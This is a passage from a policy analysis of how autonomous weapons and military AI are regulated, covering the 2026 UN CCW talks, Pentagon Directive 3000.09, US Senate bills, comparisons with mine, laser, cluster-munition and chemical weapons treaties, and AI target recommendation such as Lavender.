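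An inspector with the weapon and its mission file could measure most of what the December list described. The file would show the boundaries of the search area, when the search must end and the library of target profiles. The weapon's log would show how often it fired, and a test would show how quickly it stops on an operator's command. But the inspector could not call any of these results a breach. As the ICRC's delegate pointed out, the measures prescribe no maximum area or period. A munition that may search a whole province for a month has limits on area and duration, just like one that may search ten square kilometres for twenty minutes. The words "timely" and "significantly" don't set a measurable threshold either.

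A single set of figures would suit few weapons, since a ship's gun and a loitering munition work over very different distances and times. States could instead require commanders to record the limits for each attack before launch. Two inspectors comparing that record with the weapon's log would usually agree on whether the weapon had stayed within the limits. The limits would be checkable but not necessarily strict, because a commander could still record a whole province as the area for an attack. The July 2026 draft's requirement that these weapons be traceable, which Human Rights Watch wanted to keep, might have supported this practice. But nobody outside the armed forces would have a right to see the records. The December draft left investigations to each state's "internal mechanisms", and Türkiye put on record that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training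 data.

### Two tiers, and a ban on targeting people

Most supporters of new rules want a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Switzerland set three tests for the final text, one of which was that it keep both tiers. France later said that the adopted report had kept them.

The upper tier bans very little that was legal before. The December draft prohibited autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that armed forces cannot use in compliance with IHL. It also prohibited attacks on civilians. IHL already forbids all of this, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. The draft also banned weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. Engineers can test how predictable a weapon is, but because the ban includes the words "as required by IHL", a checker must consult existing law to find out how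 much predictability is enough.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) went further and proposed banning any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The weapon would have to recognise civilians, and also soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC also feared that armed groups would misuse these weapons and that police forces would acquire them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

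This proposal comes much closer to passing the two-checker test than a requirement of context-appropriate control does. An inspector could examine the profiles in the weapon's software and place human-shaped dummies in front of its sensors. The ban would cover a sentry gun that fires by itself at anyone crossing a border strip, but not Phalanx or a munition that seeks out tanks, even though both can kill the people inside their targets. A motorcycle profile would be a boundary case, because what the sensor detects may be mostly the rider. The ICRC's ban was left out of the report, so delegates never had to settle such cases.

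The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again by the time a munition reaches it. The ICRC traced this restriction to earlier drafts, although the December version referred more loosely to "military objects". The restriction is fairly easy to check, because a target profile either describes a type of military equipment or it does not, but trucks that both armies and civilians use would still cause arguments.

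### The case against new rules

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. It accepted that human control is important for complying with IHL, but wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods of such control" to each state. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

There is a good practical argument for leaving some choice to states. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who support binding rules, also reject a single formula for every weapon, because it would be too strict for systems that only intercept rockets or too lax for those that search for targets among civilians. An armed force also knows its own equipment and can write more detailed instructions than 128 governments could agree on. But Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on the exceptions and tell one another when they use them. Under Russia's approach,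 each state would set its own standard and judge its own compliance, which is what Austria feared when it warned against "a myriad of national approaches".

Türkiye's reservations were more legal than military. The United Nations transcript records its view that every "must" in the report reflects an existing obligation and applies only to states that already have that obligation, and only as far as they have it. This matters because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons and many of the detailed rules on precautions. Türkiye also stated that "control and human judgment" creates no new standard, that the text does not require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. Türkiye reasonably refused to take on that treaty's duties through an expert report, but as a result the same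 "must" can impose a duty on one state and not on another.

The United States preferred voluntary, non-binding norms to a treaty. Its delegation wanted governments to explain in more detail how existing IHL applies to these weapons and to exchange information about how they comply. It also proposed subgroups for specific legal and technical questions, and more meetings each year. Israel also considered existing IHL sufficient. India wanted to avoid stigmatising new technology and asked that the rules keep pace with it.

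A non-binding text can still be precise. States could agree on a voluntary maximum search time in hours, just as they could sign a treaty that requires only "appropriate" control. The American programme might produce the technical detail needed for a specification. But voluntary exchanges let each government choose what to disclose and do not oblige it to answer questions about an attack that went wrong.

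### The Review Conference and the consensus rule

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an instrument. This is a modest step beyond the group's previous task, which was to formulate "elements of an instrument". States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

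Jurist, a legal news service, attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report published by The News International, also lists Israel among the opponents. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiations at once and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

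Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the 128. Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The 98 include states that were only open to negotiating a binding instrument, while the 70 had said they were ready to start from the group's text.

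The CCW works by consensus, so these numbers could not settle the matter. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* calls this requirement an effective veto for any state. A majority vote might well have produced a negotiating mandate. The opponents' main argument in November was that existing law is enough, which they could have argued under any definition of the weapons. The difficulty of agreeing on a definition does not explain the lack of a mandate, because all the parties had accepted one eleven weeks earlier, and the United States had praised it as flexible and clear.

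The need for consensus also helps explain why the text is vague. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because he could not find a verb that every delegation would accept, and he left the status of the operational measures open for similar reasons. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, traced the divisions to geopolitical tension and the interests of defence industries. Those divisions would exist under any voting rule, but under consensus a few states could get provisions deleted for everyone.

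Still, the September agreement does not prove that the problem of definition is solved, because states accepted the wording knowing that it bound nobody. Portugal's delegate told the group that it had more room for flexibility because it was not negotiating a treaty. If the next text is to be binding, governments will have to decide which of their own weapons it covers, and they may reopen phrases that they accepted in 2026. The supporters could avoid the veto by writing a treaty outside the CCW, although Russia, South Korea and South Africa warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Such a treaty could set stricter and clearer limits, but it would bind only the states that joined, which would probably not include the United States, Russia or Israel.

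## The Pentagon's rule on human judgment: Directive 3000.09

The United States opposed a treaty in Geneva, but it has had its own written policy since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive is an internal order that binds the Pentagon's own organisations, and the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A 2017 change corrected only titles and references (*DoDD 3000.09*, 2012, as amended). A new version replaced the whole text on 25 January 2023.

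In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On 23 September Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the 2023 review process as current and a revision as a proposed remedy for slow procurement. This is weak evidence that the 2023 text was still in force, since a new version could have gone unpublished.

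### What the duty requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that leave the people who command and operate a weapon able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The duty covers three kinds of weapon:

- An *autonomous* weapon, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
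- An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. An autonomous weapon, by definition, attacks targets that no operator has approved, and the directive requires a review of most such weapons instead of banning them. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where and when to release the weapon and what it may look for. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official still cited the directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop", although the directive does not use the word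 "loop".

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the directive means that the US military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not ban these weapons. The armed forces can field one if three senior officials approve it.

### One weapon through the process

If the Army wants a munition that circles over an area of a hundred square kilometres for two hours, looking for rocket launchers, it must first classify the weapon. The munition is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if it sends video to an operator, who marks one launcher for it to hit, but it is autonomous if its software finds a launcher and attacks without an operator's approval.

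An autonomous weapon can skip the senior review if its intended use fits an exemption. Two exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons used for defence. The older one covers defending bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave a crew too little time to respond or send too many weapons at once. The other covers defending deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Both allow only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, but the directive does not require the equipment to be unoccupied, so Phalanx could qualify even when it fires at an aircraft with a pilot inside. A further exemption covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

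The Army's munition fits none of these exemptions because it searches for targets. Golden Dome interceptors would be harder to classify, since the main exemption is for "local defense" and a national missile shield protects a whole country.

The munition therefore needs approval twice. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both, with a different third official for each approval.

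| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Third official | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Human judgment | The design includes what operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations show that equipment, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon finishes within limits that match commanders' intentions, or stops or asks | No separate item |
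| Testing | Plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions, and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Later changes | No separate item | Monitoring can detect changes in surroundings, data or use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The first review comes fairly late. A major programme enters formal development at "Milestone B" in the acquisition process, so the Army could build and fly early prototypes before then. Fielding means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

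Testing must include realistic enemy countermeasures and a search for unexpected behaviour. The directive sets no pass mark. It requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated, and its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Two testers could therefore agree that the munition attacked the wrong vehicle in 4% of trials and disagree about whether it had passed.

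Software updates raise a similar problem. If the Army retrains the fielded munition's software, the weapon needs a new review only when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes in training data can significantly alter how a model behaves, so the size of an update is a poor guide to its effects. They also note that testing one version may take longer than building the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, at each firm's discretion, so that review runs alongside development.

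In cases of "urgent military need", any of the senior officials involved may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirements. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver clause does not mention the general duties on human judgment, testing and legal review, so those appear to apply even when a waiver is granted. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists a section Congress has since enacted on waivers under the directive, titled "Notification of waivers" (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

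### Classification by intention

The semi-autonomous category depends on the phrase "specific target group". The directive defines this as a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class, such as a particular model of tank. The UN chair made the same distinction, with a similar example, when he explained the phrase "specific group of targets" in paragraph 25.

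The two texts apply that line differently. Under the UN definition, a missile's status can change from one attack to the next. The directive classifies a weapon by what it is *intended* to do, which someone has to decide before development begins. That suits procurement better, but it has the same weakness as the purpose test that China and India wanted in Geneva, because most of the evidence is in the owner's own papers.

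This matters for weapons that can act alone but that armed forces use with more human involvement. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Such a drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because it "can" select and engage targets. It arguably also fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon because of how its users intend to employ it. The exemption from review depends on intended use. It covers semi-autonomous weapons without any mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", so a capability that nobody plans to use need not trigger a review.

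Commanders may not later use such a weapon autonomously without the required approval. To find a breach, a checker would need records of how a unit used the drone. Procedure matters even more for homing missiles, which count as semi-autonomous if their users' tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The directive gives no minimum probability.

Just Security also describes a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation 20 minutes after spotting it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected. The Pentagon would have classified the swarm long before the attack, so the commander, not the senior reviewers, would have to decide this question during it.

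Weapons labeled semi-autonomous still need testing and a legal review, but they do not need approval from senior officials outside the service that wants them. The directive calls for a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, but a working group of Pentagon officials advises on classification only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked who is responsible for deciding that a weapon needs review at all.

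### The arguments over flexibility

Defenders of the directive see its open wording as an advantage. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that his team had drafted it to adapt to new technology. He trusts the military to put reliability first because it has little use for weapons that fail. The approval process also produces a record, so after an accident investigators could find out who approved the weapon and which test results those officials had seen.

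This defence depends on well-resourced testers. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

Critics object that nobody has defined "appropriate" and that everyone who applies the term works for the Pentagon. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that Trump's memorandum keeps accountability in the chain of command rather than placing it with external regulators. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. Breaking Defense's account lends this some support, finding that the 2023 revision gave officials a helpful flow chart but imposed no major new limits. Clearer procedures don't by themselves weaken a control, but they are not evidence that reviewers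 ever refuse anything.

The public record doesn't show whether any weapon has gone through the directive's senior review. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of none that had. At a briefing in January 2023, an official would not tell Human Rights Watch and other groups whether any had done so since. Nine months later, DefenseScoop (2023) reported that officials were still declining to discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed. The military has reasons to keep a particular weapon secret, but they apply less strongly to the yearly number of reviews, refusals and waivers.

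Two auditors with access to the files would usually agree on whether the three officials signed and whether lawyers completed their review, but they might well disagree about whether the operators had an appropriate level of judgment. The directive's approval procedure is therefore close to a specification, while its main requirement remains a standard that the Pentagon interprets for itself.

### Attempts to write limits into law

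A statute would stop the Pentagon from loosening the rule on its own. In March 2026 Senate Democrats began drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced a bill on 17 March. It went to the Senate Armed Services Committee the same day, according to *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

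The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and from using autonomous weapons for lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The bill adds "supervision" to the directive's phrase and leaves "appropriate" undefined. It does not require humans to authorise when and how such weapons fire, although the Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin described this provision as ensuring that they do. The bill names the directive of 25 January 2023 as the benchmark for other uses of AI in these weapons, so a later rewrite of the directive would not automatically change the law.

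The bill's waiver is more precise than its prohibition. The defense secretary could waive the weapons limit for one system for up to a year, and renew the waiver, by certifying to Congress that extraordinary circumstances require it. The secretary would also have to certify that the system is no more likely than trained human operators, under equivalent conditions, to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent". Testers could measure this. If human crews made such errors in 3% of trials, a weapon would need about 100 error-free trials before testers could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. However, a weapon could pass by perfectly matching a reckless commander's intent. Oddly, the bill sets no such numerical test for a weapon that complies with the ordinary rule.

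On surveillance, the bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people or groups in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis". The ban would apply wherever the data came from, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by buying location records from a broker. It has no waiver and no exception for guarding buildings. Read literally, it would forbid the Pentagon from using AI cameras at its entrance to match every visitor's face against a list of terrorists, unless officials had a legal basis specific to each visitor. A separate sentence would forbid using AI "solely" to monitor constitutionally protected activities such as political protest. An agency could try to avoid that restriction by naming a second purpose. The bill would bind only the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency but not the FBI.

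Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on 2 June. It would bar most fully autonomous weapons and the use of AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the bill had no co-sponsors and that Gillibrand planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence authorisation bill.

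The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill on 10 June. The draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and would put the directive's review process into law. Operators would need a way to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft would also categorically ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

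The record-keeping duty would make compliance easier to check than another mention of "appropriate" judgment would. An investigator could use the records to see whether an operator or the software had chosen a target, a distinction central to the directive's definitions. The draft would also require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress, so people outside the department would have some of the evidence.

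Its surveillance clause is weaker. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association considers it less specific than the rival Democratic proposals. When NOTUS reported on the defence bill, before the directive's September deadline, the bill had not reached the Senate floor.

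## Arms treaties with measurable definitions

The Pentagon's directive and the UN report both depend on words such as "appropriate", which each armed force interprets for itself. Some older arms treaties are easier to check. A 1995 protocol defines blindness by an eye-test score, and a 2008 convention uses numbers and weights to define cluster munitions. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines defines them by what sets them off. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their purpose, and inspectors check their owners' claims.

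### Blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed banning blinding lasers in 1973. When CCW states met in Vienna in 1995, the Red Cross wanted a one-sentence rule, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The conference president proposed a longer text that prohibited using laser beams "of a nature to cause permanent blindness" against people's eyesight. The protocol that states adopted is narrower and bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several.

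These wordings can lead to different verdicts. The Red Cross sentence forbids a tank crew from deliberately blinding enemy infantry with a laser rangefinder, but the adopted ban arguably does not, because engineers designed the rangefinder to measure distance. The protocol's text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, separately requires "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness. It also does not cover incidental blinding from the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment such as gunsights.

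Article 4 defines permanent blindness as loss of sight that is irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling. Loss of sight is seriously disabling if visual acuity is below 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart, measured using both eyes. Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet from a letter to read it, while a normal eye can read it from 200 feet. Two doctors would usually agree on whether an injury meets the definition, even in the harsh case of a soldier who loses one eye completely and so falls outside it.

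However, the figure measures the injury, so anyone checking for a banned weapon still has to find out what its designers intended. Measuring the beam's power would not be enough, because even low-power beams can destroy the part of the retina that sees fine detail, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. A ban on every laser capable of blinding would therefore have covered rangefinders and other equipment that armies already used.

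### Five tests for a cluster munition

The cluster munitions convention comes closer to a specification. The United Nations copy of the text defines a cluster munition as one designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. Some exclusions depend on purpose, such as the one for munitions "designed exclusively for an air defence role". Another exclusion applies only to munitions that pass all five of the tests below.

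The table applies them to the CBU-105, an American bomb whose ten canisters release a total of 40 small warheads called skeets. For comparison, it includes BONUS, an artillery shell developed by Sweden and France.

| Test | CBU-105 | BONUS |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | No, 40 | Yes, 2 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No, about 3.4 kg | Yes, about 6.5 kg |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes |
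| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes |

The CBU-105 fails two tests, so the convention bans it. But even a numerical rule has to define what it counts, because a manufacturer might object that the canisters are the real submunitions. Each canister weighs about 29 kilograms, which is over the 20-kilogram ceiling, so the bomb would not be a cluster munition under that reading. The convention rules this out by defining an explosive submunition as one that works by detonating an explosive charge, which describes the skeets.

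The tests don't measure reliability. A submunition passes if it is "equipped with" a self-destruction mechanism, even if the mechanism often fails, but a bomb with twelve perfectly reliable submunitions is illegal. In Kaplow's terms, the rule is both under-inclusive and over-inclusive, but an inspector can apply it with a scale and a technical drawing. Canada's parliament was also able to copy the tests almost word for word into the *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (Department of Justice Canada, 2014).

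The third test for exemption from the cluster munitions convention requires a submunition to find its own target, because one that does so spreads less damage over the surrounding area. A BONUS submunition scans the ground as it falls and fires at a vehicle that matches its stored criteria, without a person's approval. It would probably meet the UN definition of an autonomous weapon unless the gunners had picked out a specific group of vehicles. A ban on all autonomous target selection would therefore prohibit a type of shell that the convention's drafters deliberately exempted.

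### Mines that a person can set off

The 1997 mine ban has no numerical threshold. It covers mines designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". A CCW protocol agreed a year earlier covered only mines "primarily designed" to do so, which let a manufacturer claim that a mine had another main purpose. The ban dropped "primarily". It also covers homemade devices because, as the ICRC's *Fourth Review Conference of the States Parties to the Convention* argues, the definition does not distinguish manufactured mines from improvised ones.

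The treaty allows anti-vehicle mines, even those with anti-handling devices that detonate them when someone tampers with them. During the negotiations, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called this exemption "the major weakness in the treaty", according to Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002). It was concerned that many of these mines could kill a person who merely walked into them. The treaty limits the exemption to devices that react when someone tries to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it. This suggests that a mine that detonates when someone disturbs it by accident is an anti-personnel mine, whatever its label.

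States disagreed about whether the Mine Ban Treaty covers anti-vehicle mines that a person could set off unintentionally. Human Rights Watch's *Mines with Sensitive Fuzes and Sensitive Antihandling Devices* (2006) listed 24 states that considered any mine a person could set off unintentionally to be banned. Denmark, France, Japan and the United Kingdom held that the treaty did not apply to anti-vehicle mines at all.

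Croatia's TMRP-6 mine can be fitted with a tilt rod, an upright rod that detonates the mine when pushed over. Croatia reported that 1.3 to 1.7 kilograms of force was enough, and a person walking through tall grass could push that hard. Germany's test was whether a person could set the mine off accidentally, and two inspectors with a force gauge would usually agree on the result. Under the British reading, they would not need to measure the force, because the mine's classification as anti-vehicle would exempt it. In 2009, the ICBL objected to treating mines as "compliant" simply because their owners declared them anti-vehicle.

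The mine ban's members disagree about whether "designed" refers to the maker's intention or to how the mine behaves. The same argument arose in the UN talks on autonomous weapons when China wanted a definition based on primary purpose. The chair's wording, "capable of", avoids this disagreement.

### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

Many dangerous chemicals have ordinary uses, so a ban based on physical features would not work for them. Chlorine purifies water, and thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, is also used in some inks. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. Those purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose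 criterion.

With the criterion alone, a checker would have to rely on what the owner says. The convention adds that the exemption lasts only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A defence laboratory can plausibly say that it needs a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but not five tonnes.

Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and where inspectors look. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and no state may hold more than one tonne of them in total for permitted purposes. Schedule 2 contains precursors such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, and governments must declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year of any one of them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared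 sites, compare the records with the equipment and can take samples.

Using a chemical as a weapon is illegal even if the chemical is not on a schedule. The Novichok nerve agent that poisoned five people in England in 2018 was unlisted, and member states added that family of agents the following year. Chlorine is still unlisted, but OPCW investigators found that Syria's air force had dropped it on towns after Syria joined the convention. A ban can therefore be based on purpose if inspectors have something physical to compare the purpose with, although inspections do not prevent every breach, as in Syria.

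### How states reached agreement

All four treaties deal with objects that an inspector can weigh, test or sample. Evidence of harm also helped the mine campaign. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts that the Norwegian Nobel Committee, which gave the campaign its 1997 Peace Prize, estimated that there were probably more than one hundred million mines in the ground. But states agreed to the laser protocol before blinding lasers had caused injuries on a comparable scale, so it is sometimes possible to ban a weapon before it has harmed many people.

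The choice of forum also mattered, because the CCW's consensus rule had let the states that used mines most block anything beyond modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months and sign a complete ban, and 122 of them did. A similar process that Norway began for cluster munitions in 2007 produced a treaty in May 2008. CCW members worked on a rival text, and a draft (United Nations, 2010) put the exempt munitions in a technical annex, but they never adopted a protocol.

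Yet the laser protocol was negotiated in the CCW, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in another consensus body. The major powers had to give up less in these treaties. The laser protocol bans only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep the other lasers they relied on. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical stocks. Precise bans have come either from talks where the main military powers gave up little they wanted or from talks held without them.

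The mine and cluster munition treaties have no standing inspectorate like the OPCW and rely mostly on reports from members and investigations by campaign groups. Even so, Global Rift reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks of anti-personnel mines, a total of more than 55 million. Members of the cluster munitions convention have destroyed 1.49 million munitions, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), although only about half of the members regularly file the required annual reports. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) found no confirmed use by any member since 2008.

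Investigators can recognise a banned weapon without being able to tell who broke the rule. They could not confirm, for example, who used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026. The term "transfer" may also be harder to apply than the definition of the weapon. Handicap International reports that the US State Department notified Congress in August 2026 of a planned shipment of nearly 50,000 cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, partly through private Bulgarian companies. Bulgaria is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, but Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States are not.

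### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions convention (Cluster Munition Monitor, *Major Findings*, 2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that all five gave Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason.

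The mine ban is so precise that states wanting to lay anti-personnel mines may have had little choice but to leave it. A government that lays them cannot plausibly claim to be obeying a treaty that bans them under all circumstances. If the treaty had required only "appropriate" use, Poland could have stayed in and reinterpreted the word. Poland withdrew instead, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk announced that it would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours, according to Reuters' *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* (2026). In the withdrawal notice that the United Nations (2025) circulated, Poland promised to use lawful military means "with proportionality and subject to military necessity". Its own commanders are the first to apply that standard, whereas outsiders could check compliance with the ban.

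Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. Under the clause quoted on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website, a withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the departing state is in an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead. Abramson reports that the other members rejected this in December, affirming that the treaty does not allow suspension. Campaign researchers have since found that Ukraine was using mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The treaty's wording made clear that Ukraine was still bound, but it could not make a country at war comply.

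### Why software is harder to inspect

A software update can change a drone's autonomy in minutes, but a bomb with 40 submunitions cannot be rebuilt overnight to carry two. If a drone finds vehicles and asks an operator to approve each attack, an update that removes the approval step turns it into an autonomous weapon with the same airframe, camera and warhead. Neither a photograph nor the wreckage of the casing would show which version of the software was running. A state can blow up its mines in front of observers, but it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a program.

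Inspectors could detect some software changes with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file is altered. A government could deposit the hash of the software it had reviewed, and inspectors could later compare it with the software in a weapon. The government would not have to share source code, a requirement Türkiye rejected in the UN talks. But a matching hash shows only that the software is unchanged, not what it does. Inspectors would also need a trustworthy way to read the weapon's memory, and the government could keep another version of the software to install in wartime.

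A physical requirement would be harder to evade. For example, states could require a fuze that cannot arm until an operator sends a coded signal after seeing the target. Engineers could examine the circuit much as they examine a mine's tilt rod. Armed forces would probably resist this because enemy jamming could then disable the weapon, and they want autonomy partly to avoid this.

Surveillance often leaves no distinctive object to examine, since the same database can serve a billing department or a secret police force. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model than the mine ban because it requires the quantity of a chemical to fit its stated purpose. If an agency says it is looking for 50 suspects but has searched the records of five million people, according to its logs, an inspector has grounds to ask why. However, a chemical plant is a fixed site with tanks that inspectors can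 sample, while inspectors of surveillance would have to rely on logs that the agency or its supplier creates, stores and can delete.

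## Targets recommended by AI and approved by a person

Software that recommends targets is even harder to bring under a ban on autonomous weapons, because it only ranks people or marks buildings on a map, and an officer decides whether to strike. As long as an officer clicks "approve" on each target, even with little thought, the software arguably falls outside the UN definition, the Pentagon's category of autonomous weapons and Amodei's limit.

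### Lavender

The best-known example comes from Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. Its sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims. Longreads (2024) reproduced the passage on how officers checked the names. Israel's military, the IDF (2024), calls it "completely false" that Lavender selects targets autonomously or that the army uses it in breach of international law, and gave a fuller answer in a reply to the Guardian.

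| Subject | +972's sources | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | "Simply a database" that cross-references existing intelligence |
| People in it | As many as 37,000 potential targets at one point | Not a list of operatives "eligible to attack" |
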